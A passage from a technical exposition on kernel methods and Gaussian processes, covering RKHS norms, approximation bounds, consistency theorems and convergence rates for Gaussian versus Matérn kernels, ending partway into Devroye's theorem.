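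Universal kernels can still make very different predictions from the same data. The earlier example had measurements of 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.1. At x = 0.5, the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 predicts 0.52, the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and the same length-scale predicts 0.41, and the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.1 predicts almost exactly zero.

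## How large the norm must grow as the approximation improves

The RKHS of a universal kernel need not contain a continuous target f₀. If it doesn't, the norms of the approximating functions must grow without bound as those functions approach f₀.

To see why, suppose a sequence of RKHS functions, all with norm at most B, converges to f₀. Among RKHS functions with a given list of values f at finitely many inputs, the smallest squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f. This quantity is therefore at most B² for every function in the sequence, and so also for f₀. By a standard theorem, a function belongs to the RKHS exactly when fᵀK⁻¹f stays below a fixed bound for every finite set of inputs, so f₀ must be in the RKHS.

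### What the Gaussian RKHS contains

In *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian RBF kernels*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006) showed that every function in the Gaussian RKHS has a power series that converges everywhere. Such functions are analytic, so their values on any small open region determine them everywhere. If one of them is constant on an open region, it is zero everywhere. The RKHS therefore contains no non-zero constants, step functions or functions that are constant in one region but not in another, provided the domain is an interval or a solid region rather than a set of isolated points.

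Polynomials are analytic, but the Gaussian RKHS contains none except zero. *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels* (Karvonen, 2021) gives a short proof. Suppose a function in the RKHS equals a polynomial p on the interval from 0 to 1. The function extends to an analytic function in the RKHS on the whole line. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so the extension is p. But every function in the RKHS on the whole line tends to zero at infinity, and no polynomial except zero does.

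Even a Gaussian bump can lie outside the RKHS if it is too narrow. Minh (2012), in *Further Properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proved that the bump exp(−(x − c)²/2w²) belongs to the RKHS if and only if its width w is greater than ℓ/√2, or about 0.71ℓ. In one dimension, its squared norm is

1/√(μ(2 − μ)), where μ = ℓ²/w²

The squared norm equals 1 when w = ℓ and goes to infinity as w falls towards 0.71ℓ. It also goes to infinity, but much more slowly, as the bump widens and flattens towards a constant. For ℓ = 1 and the interval from 0 to 1, a bump centred at 0.5 with width 3.54 stays within 0.01 of the constant function 1 and has a squared norm of only 2.6. A bump of width 354 stays within one millionth and has a squared norm of 250. The constant function is outside the RKHS, but functions of modest norm approximate it closely on this interval.

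The Matérn spaces are much larger. On a bounded domain they contain every polynomial, as Karvonen shows, along with functions that vanish outside an arbitrarily small ball. The Matérn norm involves derivatives only up to order ν + d/2. In one dimension, the function |x − 1/2| therefore belongs to the RKHS when ν = 1/2, but its kink excludes it when ν = 3/2 or 5/2.

The two cases differ in how fast the kernel's spectral density falls at high frequencies. If it falls at least as fast as exp(−α‖ω‖) for some α > 0, then by Karvonen's theorem the RKHS contains only analytic functions and excludes the polynomials. If it equals exp(−α‖ω‖^b) with b between 0 and 1, the RKHS contains all polynomials on a bounded domain, even though all its functions are infinitely differentiable.

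### The smallest norm for a given accuracy

Let N(ε) be the infimum of the squared norms of RKHS functions within sup-norm distance ε of f₀. If the kernel is universal and f₀ is continuous, N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. If f₀ is in the RKHS, N(ε) never exceeds ‖f₀‖². Otherwise, N(ε) goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, bound this growth for targets of smoothness β, meaning roughly that f₀ has β square-integrable derivatives. (A definition through the Fourier transform covers fractional values of β.) Their bounds are:

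- Matérn kernel, β ≤ ν: N(ε) ≤ C·(1/ε)^((2ν + d − 2β)/β)
- Gaussian kernel, β > d/2: N(ε) ≤ exp(C·(1/ε)^(2/(β − d/2)))

The constants C differ between the two bounds and do not depend on ε. The Matérn bound also requires f₀ to have Hölder (pointwise) smoothness β.

The proofs build an approximation by writing f₀ as a mixture of waves and removing the frequencies above a cutoff Ω. What remains belongs to the RKHS, and its squared norm is at most a constant times

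∫ |f̂₀(ω)|² / m(ω) dω over frequencies up to Ω

where f̂₀ is the Fourier transform of f₀ and m is the kernel's spectral density. High frequencies are expensive because m is small there. For a Matérn kernel, 1/m grows like Ω^(2ν + d), so with d = 1 and ν = 2.5, doubling a large cutoff multiplies it by about 64. For a Gaussian kernel, 1/m grows like exp(ℓ²Ω²/2), so doubling the cutoff raises this factor to the fourth power. A target of limited smoothness has some content at arbitrarily high frequencies, so better approximations keep requiring higher cutoffs.

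As an example, take one input dimension, a target of smoothness 1.5 and a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5. A suitable target is |x − 1/2|^1.5, whose slope is continuous but whose curvature is infinite at 1/2. The exponent in the Matérn bound is (5 + 1 − 3)/1.5 = 2, and the exponent inside the Gaussian bound is 2/(1.5 − 0.5) = 2. With both constants set to 1, the bounds on the squared norm are:

| Accuracy ε | Matérn, (1/ε)² | Gaussian, exp((1/ε)²) |
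|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.05 | 400 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ |

At ε = 0.1, the Matérn bound gives 100 and the Gaussian bound gives e¹⁰⁰. These figures illustrate the form of the bounds and are not estimates of actual norms. The constant in the Gaussian bound is inside the exponential, so changing it from 1 to 1/4 reduces e¹⁰⁰ to e²⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. Part of the gap comes from the extra assumption in the Matérn bound. If the Gaussian bound uses the same assumption and the same gradual cutoff as the Matérn proof, the power of 1/ε in its exponent falls from 2 to 2/β = 1.33. The bound at ε = 0.1 is then about 2 × 10⁹, still far above 100.

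### How much is known about the true growth

Lower bounds are needed to show that the norm has to be large, and some are known for the Gaussian kernel. Smale and Zhou (2003), in *Estimating the Approximation Error in Learning Theory*, considered the smallest root-mean-square error that functions of norm at most B can achieve when the inputs are uniform on a cube. If the target is not infinitely differentiable, this error cannot fall as fast as any power of 1/B, however small the power. The sup-norm error is at least as large, so no power of 1/ε can bound N(ε).

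Van der Vaart and van Zanten prove exponential growth for a narrower class of targets, those that vanish near the boundary of the unit cube and whose Fourier transforms fall no faster than some power ‖ω‖^(−k). For these targets, N(ε) is at least of order exp(b·(1/ε)^v) for some positive b and v. The proof gives values of v below 1/(k − d/2). A target of smoothness 1.5 in one dimension can have k = 2.1, so v is below 0.63, while the exponent in the upper bound is 2. With the constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is at most about 70 and the upper bound is e¹⁰⁰. The growth is exponential, but at moderate accuracy the bounds are too far apart to give a close estimate of the norm.

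The true rate may be much closer to the lower end. Dommel and Lakshmanan (2025), in *Uniform convergence for Gaussian kernel ridge regression*, restate an upper bound from Smale and Zhou, in which the smallest mean squared error within norm B is at most a constant times (ln B)^(−β/2). They conjecture that the exponent can be improved to −2β. For β = 1.5 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, again with constants of 1, the norm needed is at most e⁴⁶⁴ under the proven bound and at most about 100 under the conjectured one. The conjectured limit would rise to e¹⁰⁰ at an error of 0.001.

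The RKHS of a Matérn kernel is a Sobolev space of order s = ν + d/2. Smale and Zhou show that functions with RKHS norm at most B can approximate a target of smoothness β < s with root-mean-square error at most a constant times B^(−β/(s − β)). They also prove a converse, which implies that only targets of smoothness roughly β or more can achieve that rate. In the example, s = 3 and the error falls like 1/B, so an error of 0.1 again corresponds to a squared norm of 100.

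### What a large norm means for learning

The earlier bound of B/√n on the Rademacher complexity of a norm ball has a short derivation. Let s₁, …, sₙ be random signs. By the reproducing property, the largest value of (1/n)Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ) over functions of norm at most B is

(B/n)·‖Σᵢ sᵢk(·, xᵢ)‖

The squared norm in this expression is Σᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Averaging over the signs removes every term with i ≠ j and leaves Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ), which equals n when k(x, x) = 1. The average norm is therefore at most √n, so the complexity is at most B/√n.

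In the example, the Matérn kernel's squared norm of 100 gives B = 10, the earlier case that needed 10,000 training examples for a complexity bound of 0.1. The Gaussian kernel's squared norm gives B = e⁵⁰, which requires about 3 × 10⁴⁵ training examples for the same bound. For any realistic sample, the resulting bound on the estimation error is larger than any error that could plausibly occur.

However, an empty bound does not show that learning fails. The derivation uses only the values k(x, x), not the shape of the ball, which for a Gaussian kernel is long in a few directions and extremely thin in the rest. Smale and Zhou account for this shape by using the covering number of a class, which is the number of sup-norm balls of radius η needed to cover it. For a Gaussian kernel, the logarithm of the covering number grows at most like (ln(B/η))^(d + 1), while the corresponding bound for kernels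 of finite smoothness grows like a power of B/η. With d = 1 and η = 0.1, raising B from 10 to e⁵⁰ raises (ln(B/η))² only from 21 to about 2,700. Smale and Zhou conclude that the two types of kernel need similar numbers of examples, despite the very different norms.

In their calculation, the required sample grows like M², where M is the largest prediction error of any function in the ball. They treat M as fixed, but it has to grow with B because the ball contains the function B·k(·, x), which equals B at x.

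Dommel and Lakshmanan avoid this problem by analysing kernel ridge regression directly. Their argument relies on the effective dimension, the sum of μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) over the kernel's eigenvalues μⱼ, which is roughly the number of eigenfunctions that a penalty λ leaves free to fit the data. For a Gaussian kernel it is at most a constant times (ln(1/λ))^d, so in one dimension, reducing the penalty from e⁻¹⁰ to e⁻¹⁰⁰ multiplies this bound by only ten. They prove that with a fixed length-scale and a penalty that shrinks exponentially in a power of n, the error falls like a power of 1/n for sufficiently smooth targets outside the RKHS. A fitted function can have an enormous norm and still predict well. But double-precision arithmetic has a relative accuracy of about 10⁻¹⁶, so a penalty of e⁻¹⁰⁰ would be lost in rounding error.

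### Which targets need large norms

Sutherland suggests that the functions people care about may not need enormous norms. Whether they do depends on how sharply the target varies compared with the length-scale, and on how much accuracy the task requires.

Analytic targets are much easier for the Gaussian kernel to approximate than targets of finite smoothness. If the Fourier transform of f₀ falls roughly like exp(−γ‖ω‖^r) with 1 ≤ r < 2, van der Vaart and van Zanten bound N(ε) by the exponential of a constant times (ln(1/ε))^(2/r). This bound grows faster than any power of 1/ε but far more slowly than the exponential of a power of 1/ε. If r > 2, the target is in the RKHS and the norm stays bounded as ε shrinks.

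Classification targets often have sharp boundaries. Smale and Zhou note that some applications of support vector machines model the target as an indicator function, which is 1 inside a region and 0 outside. No continuous function approximates such a jump closely in sup norm. Label noise causes a related difficulty when the label +1 has a probability strictly between 1/2 and 1 throughout some region. The hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, is then smallest when the predictor is exactly 1 across that region. Steinwart and colleagues point out that no function in the Gaussian RKHS achieves this minimum.

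But a classifier needs only the correct sign. If there is a gap between the two classes, a gently sloping function with a moderate norm can separate them, even though the indicator function is hard to approximate. For data that a function f\* separates with a margin, Sutherland bounds the error rate of a support vector machine in terms of ‖f\*‖/√n, so the norm of the indicator does not matter.

The norm also depends on the length-scale. Steinwart and colleagues prove that reducing it from ℓ to ℓ′ gives a strictly larger RKHS and increases the norm of any function already in the space by a factor of at most (ℓ/ℓ′)^(d/2). Halving the length-scale therefore multiplies a norm by at most 1.41 in one dimension and 32 in ten. There is no corresponding limit on how much the norm can fall, since a bump of width 0.5 is outside the RKHS when ℓ = 1 (its norm is infinite) but has norm 1 when ℓ = 0.5.

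Shortening the length-scale as the required accuracy increases can remove the exponential growth. In the frequency calculation, setting ℓ = 1/Ω keeps exp(ℓ²Ω²/2) at about 1.65, and the remaining factor grows only as Ω^d. The extreme norms therefore come from combining a fixed length-scale with a target of limited smoothness. Van der Vaart and van Zanten recommend adapting the length-scale to the data, and this restored good learning rates in their earlier work.

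### Comparison with shallow neural networks

A function that needs a large norm to approximate with a Gaussian kernel can be easy to represent in another universal model. For example, |x − 1/2| is the sum of two ReLU units, max(0, x − 1/2) and max(0, 1/2 − x), but it is outside the Gaussian RKHS because it has a kink.

Kumar, Parhi and Belkin (2025), in *A Gap Between the Gaussian RKHS and Neural Networks*, compare the Gaussian RKHS with the space of functions that single-hidden-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width can represent with a finite norm. This norm measures, roughly, the total size of the weights that the function requires. On a bounded domain with a reasonably regular boundary, known results imply that the network space strictly contains the Gaussian RKHS.

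Kumar and colleagues prove that this containment fails on the whole of d-dimensional space when d is odd. Their construction adds up Gaussian bumps with heights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, centred far apart. Because the bumps hardly overlap, the squared RKHS norm is close to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. The network norm is at least a constant multiple of the sum of the heights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. They describe these as functions on which kernel methods can do "strictly better" than neural networks, but the theorem compares norms, not test errors. The construction also needs infinitely many well-separated centres, which cannot fit in a bounded domain.

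## What consistency theorems promise as data grow

Kernel ridge regression with a universal kernel is consistent if the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, meaning that its test error converges to the lowest achievable value as the sample grows. Universality provides one step of the proof but does not determine how much data convergence takes. For GPs, some theorems also give convergence rates, which can differ greatly between two universal kernels.

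### Where universality enters the proof

Suppose that the labels lie between −1 and 1 and that k(x, x) = 1. It is convenient to state the penalty relative to the average squared error, so that the fitted function f̂ minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + τ‖f‖²

In the earlier notation, τ = λ/n. Let g be any fixed function in the RKHS. Since f̂ is the minimiser, it scores no worse than g on this objective. Let D be the largest gap between training error and test error among g and all the functions that the method could select. Then

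test error of f̂ ≤ σ² + E[(g(X) − f₀(X))²] + τ‖g‖² + 2D

The second and third terms concern approximation. If the kernel is universal and f₀ is continuous, some g in the RKHS makes the second term smaller than ε/2. This is the only step in the proof that uses universality. Because g has a finite norm, the third term also falls below ε/2 once τ is small enough. Both terms therefore vanish as τ goes to zero.

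The last term concerns estimation. The objective is at most 1 at the zero function, so τ‖f̂‖² is at most 1 and f̂ lies in the ball of radius B = 1/√τ. The Rademacher complexity of this ball is at most B/√n. Predictions can be as large as B, where the squared error changes by roughly 2B per unit of prediction, so the bound on D is of order B²/√n, or 1/(τ√n). This bound tends to zero as n grows if τ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

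The schedule τ = n^(−1/4) meets both conditions. Suppose g needs a squared norm of 100, as in the earlier Matérn example. With 10,000 examples, τ is 0.1 and τ‖g‖² is 10, which is useless because predicting zero everywhere has a test error of at most 1. Reducing τ‖g‖² to 0.1 takes 10¹² examples. If the squared norm is e¹⁰⁰, as in the Gaussian example, it takes more than 10¹⁷⁷ examples, even though the method is consistent in both cases.

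The 1/√n limit on how fast the penalty can shrink comes from this simple proof, which uses only the norm of f̂. The analysis by Dommel and Lakshmanan described earlier allows a much smaller penalty for sufficiently smooth targets.

### Steinwart's theorems for classifiers

A support vector machine with labels of ±1 minimises

‖f‖² + cₙ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

usually with a constant offset added to f. Dividing by n·cₙ shows that the penalty relative to the average loss is τ = 1/(n·cₙ). In 2001 Steinwart proved that with a Gaussian kernel on a compact domain in d dimensions, the sequence cₙ = n^(b−1) gives a consistent classifier for any b between 0 and 1/d. (He writes β for b, but β stands for smoothness here.) The relative penalty is then τ = n^(−b). His theorem covered problems with a constant noise level, where every label is wrong with the same probability p < 1/2.

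His argument is a comparison like the one for ridge regression. Universality supplies a function f\* in the RKHS that is close to 1 where the label +1 is more likely and close to −1 where the label −1 is more likely. Its average loss is about 2p. Let E be the region where the fitted classifier predicts the less likely label. The average loss there is at least 1, and elsewhere it is at least 2p. The fitted function cannot score worse than f\*, so

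2p + (1 − 2p)·P(E) ≤ 2p + τ‖f\*‖²

approximately, which gives P(E) ≤ τ‖f\*‖²/(1 − 2p). The region of wrong predictions shrinks with τ.

This comparison works only if the sample is representative. Steinwart divides the domain into cells small enough that no function of norm 1/√τ changes much within one, and requires each cell to receive roughly its expected share of correct and incorrect labels. If there are M cells, the probability that this fails is at most 3M·exp(−2δ²n/M²), where δ is a small tolerance. For the Gaussian kernel, the cell width shrinks in proportion to √τ, so M grows like τ^(−d/2) = n^(bd/2). The failure probability goes to zero if M² grows more slowly than n, which holds when b < 1/d.

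In ten dimensions b must be below 0.1, so with a million examples the relative penalty must stay above 0.25. Keeping c fixed as the sample grows, as is common, corresponds to b = 1, which is outside the permitted range in every dimension. Steinwart conjectured that a fixed c suits only noise-free problems with a gap between the two classes. He proved that, on such problems, a support vector machine with a universal kernel and fixed c makes no errors on new data, with probability at least 1 − exp(−ρn), where ρ > 0 depends on the problem and on c.

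The alternating stripes from earlier are a problem of this kind. Polynomial kernels do little better than chance on them, while a Gaussian kernel, because it is universal, classifies them perfectly with enough data.

The restriction to constant noise was serious. If the noise level varies between 10 and 20 per cent over the domain, the 2001 bound allows an excess error rate of up to 0.5, so it guarantees nothing useful. Steinwart removed the restriction in 2002 by splitting the domain into zones of nearly constant noise and treating each in turn. With the same sequence cₙ, the classifier is consistent for every distribution on a compact domain.

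The constants in the 2002 proof show how little it guarantees for a given sample. To bring the excess error rate below ε, the proof requires n·cₙ to be at least 34‖f\*‖²/ε, which is 34,000 for a squared norm of 100 and ε = 0.1. Since n·cₙ = n^b and b < 1/d, the sample must exceed 34,000 in one dimension, about 1.2 billion in two and 10⁴⁵ in ten. The accompanying probability bound is even weaker in low dimensions, because for ε = 0.1 it gives no information below about 10²¹ examples, whatever the kernel. Steinwart designed the proof to establish a limit, so these figures don't estimate how many examples a support vector machine needs in practice. A better proof could not give one rate for all problems either, because no classifier has a rate that holds for every distribution.

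Steinwart extended the result in 2005 to a wide range of losses, including the squared loss, which covers kernel ridge regression used as a classifier. One part of his proof depends only on the loss, and requires that any function that nearly minimises the average loss also nearly minimises the error rate. Some losses fail this condition, such as a hinge loss that counts three times as much for examples labelled −1 as for those labelled +1. Where the label +1 has probability 0.6, predicting 1 gives an average loss of 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4, and predicting −1 gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The classifier therefore learns to predict −1, the less likely label. Neither a universal kernel nor unlimited data corrects this, because minimising this loss does not minimise the error rate.

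### Approximation on average is enough

The second term in the ridge bound is an average squared error, so the proof needs a good approximation only on average over the inputs. *A short note on extension theorems and their connection to universal consistency* (Christmann, Dumpert and Xiang, 2016) points out that the sup norm in the definition of a universal kernel is therefore stronger than consistency requires.

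Averaging also handles discontinuous targets, such as the best classifier, which jumps from −1 to 1 at a class boundary. Christmann and colleagues use Lusin's theorem, which states that any measurable function is continuous when restricted to some closed set of probability at least 1 − ε. An extension theorem then gives a continuous function on the whole domain that agrees with the target on that set, so the RKHS only has to approximate this function. For a classifier, the construction replaces each jump with a steep slope over a strip so narrow that inputs rarely fall in it.

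A kernel can be adequate for a particular input distribution without being universal. Consider this kernel on the interval from 0 to 1:

k(x, y) = xy·exp(−(x − y)²/2)

Every function in the kernel's RKHS is zero at x = 0, so each is at least 1 away from the constant function 1 in sup norm. But if the inputs are uniformly distributed, that point has probability zero, and functions in the RKHS come arbitrarily close to the constant in average squared error.

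However, if the guarantee must cover every input distribution, universality is again necessary, at least for continuous kernels on a compact domain. A kernel that is not universal has a cancelling measure, which yields a distribution on which the kernel fails. The earlier weights for quadratics were −1, 3, −3 and 1 at the inputs 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose these inputs occur with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 and have noise-free labels −1, 1, −1 and 1. For any quadratic f, the average of f(X) times the label is then zero, so the average squared error is 1 + E[f(X)²]. No quadratic does better than predicting zero everywhere, however many training examples there are.

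### What the theorems assume

The guarantees depend on several conditions, and universality implies none of them:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution. If a data set contains ten copies of each measurement, n overstates the amount of information tenfold, and the penalty schedule is wrong for the real sample size.
- New inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If the new distribution never makes any region more than R times as likely as before, the average squared distance from f₀ grows by a factor of at most R. If it gives positive probability to a region where training inputs never fall, there is no guarantee there.
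- The penalty follows a schedule fixed in advance as a function of n. In practice people usually tune it on the data, and that procedure needs its own analysis.
- The labels are bounded or do not have too heavy a tail, and the loss suits the task.

A consistency theorem describes how a model behaves over a sequence of growing samples. It does not bound the error of a model fitted to one data set of known size.

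### When a Gaussian process posterior converges

For a GP, the analogous question is whether the posterior concentrates around the true function f₀. It can do so in sup norm only if f₀ is in the prior's support, because the posterior assigns no probability outside that support, however much data there is.

Being in the support is also enough for consistency, and van der Vaart and van Zanten give a formula for how fast the posterior converges. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², a function whose root-mean-square distance from f₀ at the n inputs is ε has roughly exp(−nε²/2σ²) times the likelihood of f₀. Distant functions therefore lose weight exponentially fast as n grows, but they may start with nearly all the prior probability. The posterior concentrates on functions close to f₀ if the prior gives them a probability of at least about exp(−nε²).

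The concentration function measures how little probability they have:

φ(ε) = N(ε) − ln P(‖W‖∞ < ε)

Here W is a draw from the prior, and N(ε) is the smallest squared RKHS norm needed to come within ε of f₀. The second part measures how rarely a draw stays within ε of zero, and the first measures how much more rarely it stays within ε of f₀. Up to constants, φ(ε) equals minus the logarithm of the prior probability that a draw lies within ε of f₀ in sup norm.

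To find the rate, let εₙ be the solution of

φ(εₙ) = n·εₙ²

The theorem bounds the expected squared distance between f₀ and a draw from the posterior by a constant times εₙ². The posterior mean satisfies the same bound. If the kernel is universal and f₀ is continuous, φ(ε) is finite for every ε > 0, so εₙ goes to zero and the posterior is consistent, even if f₀ is outside the RKHS. If f₀ is outside the prior's support, φ(ε) is infinite for small ε and the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

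Having enough prior probability near f₀ does not complete the proof, because the prior could also contain so many distant functions that some fit the data by luck. Van der Vaart and van Zanten therefore find a set that contains nearly all the prior probability and that roughly exp(nε²) small balls can cover. For each ball away from f₀, a statistical test distinguishes its functions from f₀ with an exponentially small chance of error, and there are few enough balls that the total chance of error stays small. For GP priors, the concentration function also bounds the number of balls, so no separate calculation is needed.

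The basic theorem measures distance only at the training inputs. The same rate holds for new inputs if their density on the unit cube is bounded above and away from zero, and if the draws and the target are smooth enough. For a Matérn kernel, both ν and the smoothness of the target must exceed d/2, which in ten dimensions means more than five derivatives.

### Matching the kernel to the target

The minimax rate is the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for all functions of smoothness β at once. In d dimensions it is

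n^(−β/(2β + d))

A rough calculation shows where the minimax rate comes from. If the domain is divided into cells of width h, each cell contains about n·hᵈ measurements. Averaging within a cell leaves a noise error of order 1/√(n·hᵈ), and a local polynomial fit misses the target by order h^β. The two errors balance when h = n^(−1/(2β + d)), and both then equal the minimax rate.

For a Matérn kernel and a target with β ≤ ν, the bound on N(ε) from the previous section dominates the concentration function. Setting (1/ε)^((2ν + d − 2β)/β) equal to nε² gives ε = n^(−β/(2ν + d)). If the target is smoother than the draws, the other part of the function takes over. Van der Vaart and van Zanten combine the two cases into one rate:

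n^(−min(ν, β)/(2ν + d))

This rate equals the minimax rate only if ν = β. A result by Castillo shows that these bounds are typically tight, so a mismatch between ν and β slows the posterior's convergence and doesn't just loosen the bound.

A Matérn prior is therefore optimal when the target f₀ is as rough as the prior's draws. Such a target lies outside the RKHS, whose functions are smoother than the draws by d/2. An earlier analysis by Seeger and colleagues assumed that f₀ was in the RKHS. Van der Vaart and van Zanten object that this excludes every case in which the Matérn prior is optimal.

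A Gaussian kernel with a fixed length-scale is far smoother than any target with finite β. Setting the earlier upper bound on its N(ε), the exponential of a constant times (1/ε)^(2/(β − d/2)), equal to nε² and taking logarithms gives a rate that depends only on ln n:

(1/ln n)^(β/2 − d/4)

The table compares the rates for d = 1 and β = 2, with every constant set to 1.

| Kernel | Rate | 1,000 points | 1,000,000 points |
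|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 2 (minimax) | n^(−2/5) | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | n^(−3/8) | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | n^(−1/3) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Matérn, ν = 5 | n^(−2/11) | 0.28 | 0.081 |
| Gaussian, fixed length-scale | (1/ln n)^(3/4) | 0.23 | 0.14 |

All these kernels are universal. A small error in choosing ν does little harm, but the Gaussian kernel's bound barely improves with a thousand times more data. By these figures, the Gaussian kernel would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ points to reach the error that the minimax rate gives with a thousand points.

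The figure for the Gaussian kernel is an upper bound, so the true error could be smaller. Van der Vaart and van Zanten prove that the error does shrink only logarithmically for the targets covered by their exponential lower bound on N(ε), described in the previous section. For each such target, there is a power l for which the posterior probability of the ball of radius (1/ln n)^l around f₀ goes to zero as n grows. The error therefore falls more slowly than every positive power of 1/n.

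The theorem does not show that 3/4 is the right power. The lower bound on N(ε) gives the result for any power l above k − d/2, where the target's Fourier transform falls no faster than ‖ω‖^(−k). With β = 2 and d = 1, a target can have k = 2.6, so l must exceed 2.1. At a million points, (1/ln n)^2.1 is 0.004, the same as the minimax figure. The proof therefore establishes that the Gaussian kernel eventually does worse than the minimax rate, but not that it already does so at a million points.

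The ranking changes for very smooth targets. If the Fourier transform of f₀ falls roughly like exp(−γ‖ω‖^r) with r ≥ 1, the Gaussian kernel achieves the rate (ln n)^(1/r)/√n, close to the 1/√n typical of models with a fixed number of parameters. Van der Vaart and van Zanten regard this as weak evidence in the kernel's favour because few functions are that smooth. Judging by the asymptotic rate, they call the fixed Gaussian kernel's performance "disastrous" for targets of finite smoothness.

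### Making the length-scale random

The slow rate comes from keeping the length-scale fixed. As the previous section explained, shortening it as the required accuracy increases removes the exponential growth of the norm. For a one-dimensional target of smoothness β, a suitable length-scale with n data points is n^(−1/(2β + 1)), although β is usually unknown. If β = 2, this length-scale is about 0.25 at a thousand points and 0.06 at a million.

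Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2009), in *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation Using a Gaussian Random Field with Inverse Gamma Bandwidth*, solve this by giving the length-scale a prior. They draw a function W from a GP with a Gaussian kernel and an independent random number A, where Aᵈ has a gamma distribution, and use W(Ax) as the prior for f₀. The length-scale is proportional to 1/A. When A is large, a long stretch of W is squeezed into the unit cube, so the draw varies more rapidly.

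Under the gamma distribution, the probability that A exceeds a is roughly exp(−c·aᵈ) for some constant c. A target of smoothness β requires a ≈ n^(1/(2β + d)), so the exponent is of order n^(d/(2β + d)), which equals nε² when ε is the minimax rate. The prior therefore gives the right length-scales just enough probability for the posterior to identify them, whatever β is.

The resulting rate is the minimax rate multiplied by a power of ln n:

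n^(−β/(2β + d)) · (ln n)^((4β + d)/(4β + 2d))

The same prior achieves this rate for every β > 0, and the rate comes close to 1/√n for very smooth targets. The theorem covers regression with Gaussian noise at fixed inputs in the unit cube, and parallel theorems cover classification and density estimation.

The logarithmic factor matters at ordinary sample sizes. With d = 1, β = 2 and constants set to 1, the rate formula gives 0.36 at a thousand points, which is worse than the 0.23 for a fixed length-scale. At a million points it gives 0.042, much better than the fixed length-scale's 0.14. Van der Vaart and van Zanten conjecture that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable with this prior, though perhaps not one with this power.

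Van der Vaart and van Zanten's theorem covers a method that averages over all length-scales, weighted by the posterior. A common alternative is to select one length-scale from the data, such as the one that makes the observed labels most probable. They mention this as another remedy in their 2011 paper but do not prove a rate for it.

### Predicting from the nearest neighbours

Exact GP regression takes time proportional to n³, which makes it impractical for the very large samples that asymptotic theorems describe. One alternative applies the usual GP formulas to only the m training points nearest each new input. Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026), in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, prove consistency for this method and for a related one from spatial statistics.

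If m stays fixed while n grows, the m neighbours get closer to the new input, so their kernel scores with it and with one another all approach s, the kernel's value at distance zero. The posterior mean then gives every neighbour the same weight, s/(σ² + ms). The prediction is therefore the average of the m labels multiplied by a shrinkage factor of ms/(σ² + ms), which Allison and colleagues correct for. The noise in that average has variance σ²/m, so after this correction the test error converges to σ²(1 + 1/m). With 100 neighbours, this is 1 per cent above the lowest achievable value.

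m has to grow with the sample size n to remove the remainder. Allison and colleagues prove that the test error converges to its minimum if m grows like n^γ with γ between 0 and 1/3. The proof assumes that the target is bounded and continuous almost everywhere, the noise variance is bounded, and very distant inputs are sufficiently rare. It also assumes that the kernel decreases strictly with distance and does not fall too steeply near zero.

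The proof by Allison and colleagues bounds the difference between the GP prediction and a plain average of the neighbours' labels, then relies on the known consistency of nearest-neighbour averaging. It does not use universality. They also show that, as n grows, the error becomes insensitive to the length-scale, the kernel's scale and the assumed noise variance. They checked both the convergence and this insensitivity in simulations with more than 10¹¹ data points.

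Their rate theorem covers targets of smoothness q ≤ 1, meaning that f₀ changes by at most a constant times r^q over a distance r. The kernel has a similar exponent p, equal to 1 for the Gaussian kernel and to the smaller of ν and 1 for a Matérn kernel. If m grows like n^(2p/(2p + d)), the average squared error is at most a constant times

n^(−2·min(p, q)/(2p + d))

This version requires d > 4(p + min(p, q)), and another result covers lower dimensions when the inputs fill a bounded convex region. The formula matches the minimax rate only if p = q, although Allison and colleagues call it minimax. In ten dimensions, with a Gaussian kernel and a target with q = 1/2, the squared error falls like n^(−1/12), whereas the minimax rate is n^(−1/11).

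In this theorem, the method converges at a rate that is a power of n, even with a Gaussian kernel of fixed length-scale, whereas the full posterior with the same kernel can converge at only a logarithmic rate. As n grows, the neighbours used for each prediction come from a smaller region, so the method never has to fit the whole target with a single function of limited norm.

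## Lower bounds on what kernels learn from limited data

The convergence rates for GPs all assume something about the target, such as how many derivatives it has. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no learning method has a rate that holds for every distribution. Even for smooth targets, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of input variables. The most common kernels have a further limitation when these variables are numerous and evenly spread.

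### Devroye's theorem

Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved a theorem about classification with two labels. For any learning rule, any number R\* between 0 and 1/2, and any sequence of positive numbers a₁, a₂, … that converges to zero, there is a single distribution of inputs and labels for which the lowest achievable error rate is R\* and the rule's error rate exceeds R\* + aₙ for infinitely many sample sizes n. The sequence can fall extremely slowly. For example, 1/ln(ln n) is still 0.18 at n = 10¹⁰⁰.

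The idea of the proof is easiest to see without label noise. Let the inputs be the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, with probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, …, and fix the label of each point by tossing a fair coin. After n examples, the average probability that a new input is a point missing from the sample is

Uₙ = Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ

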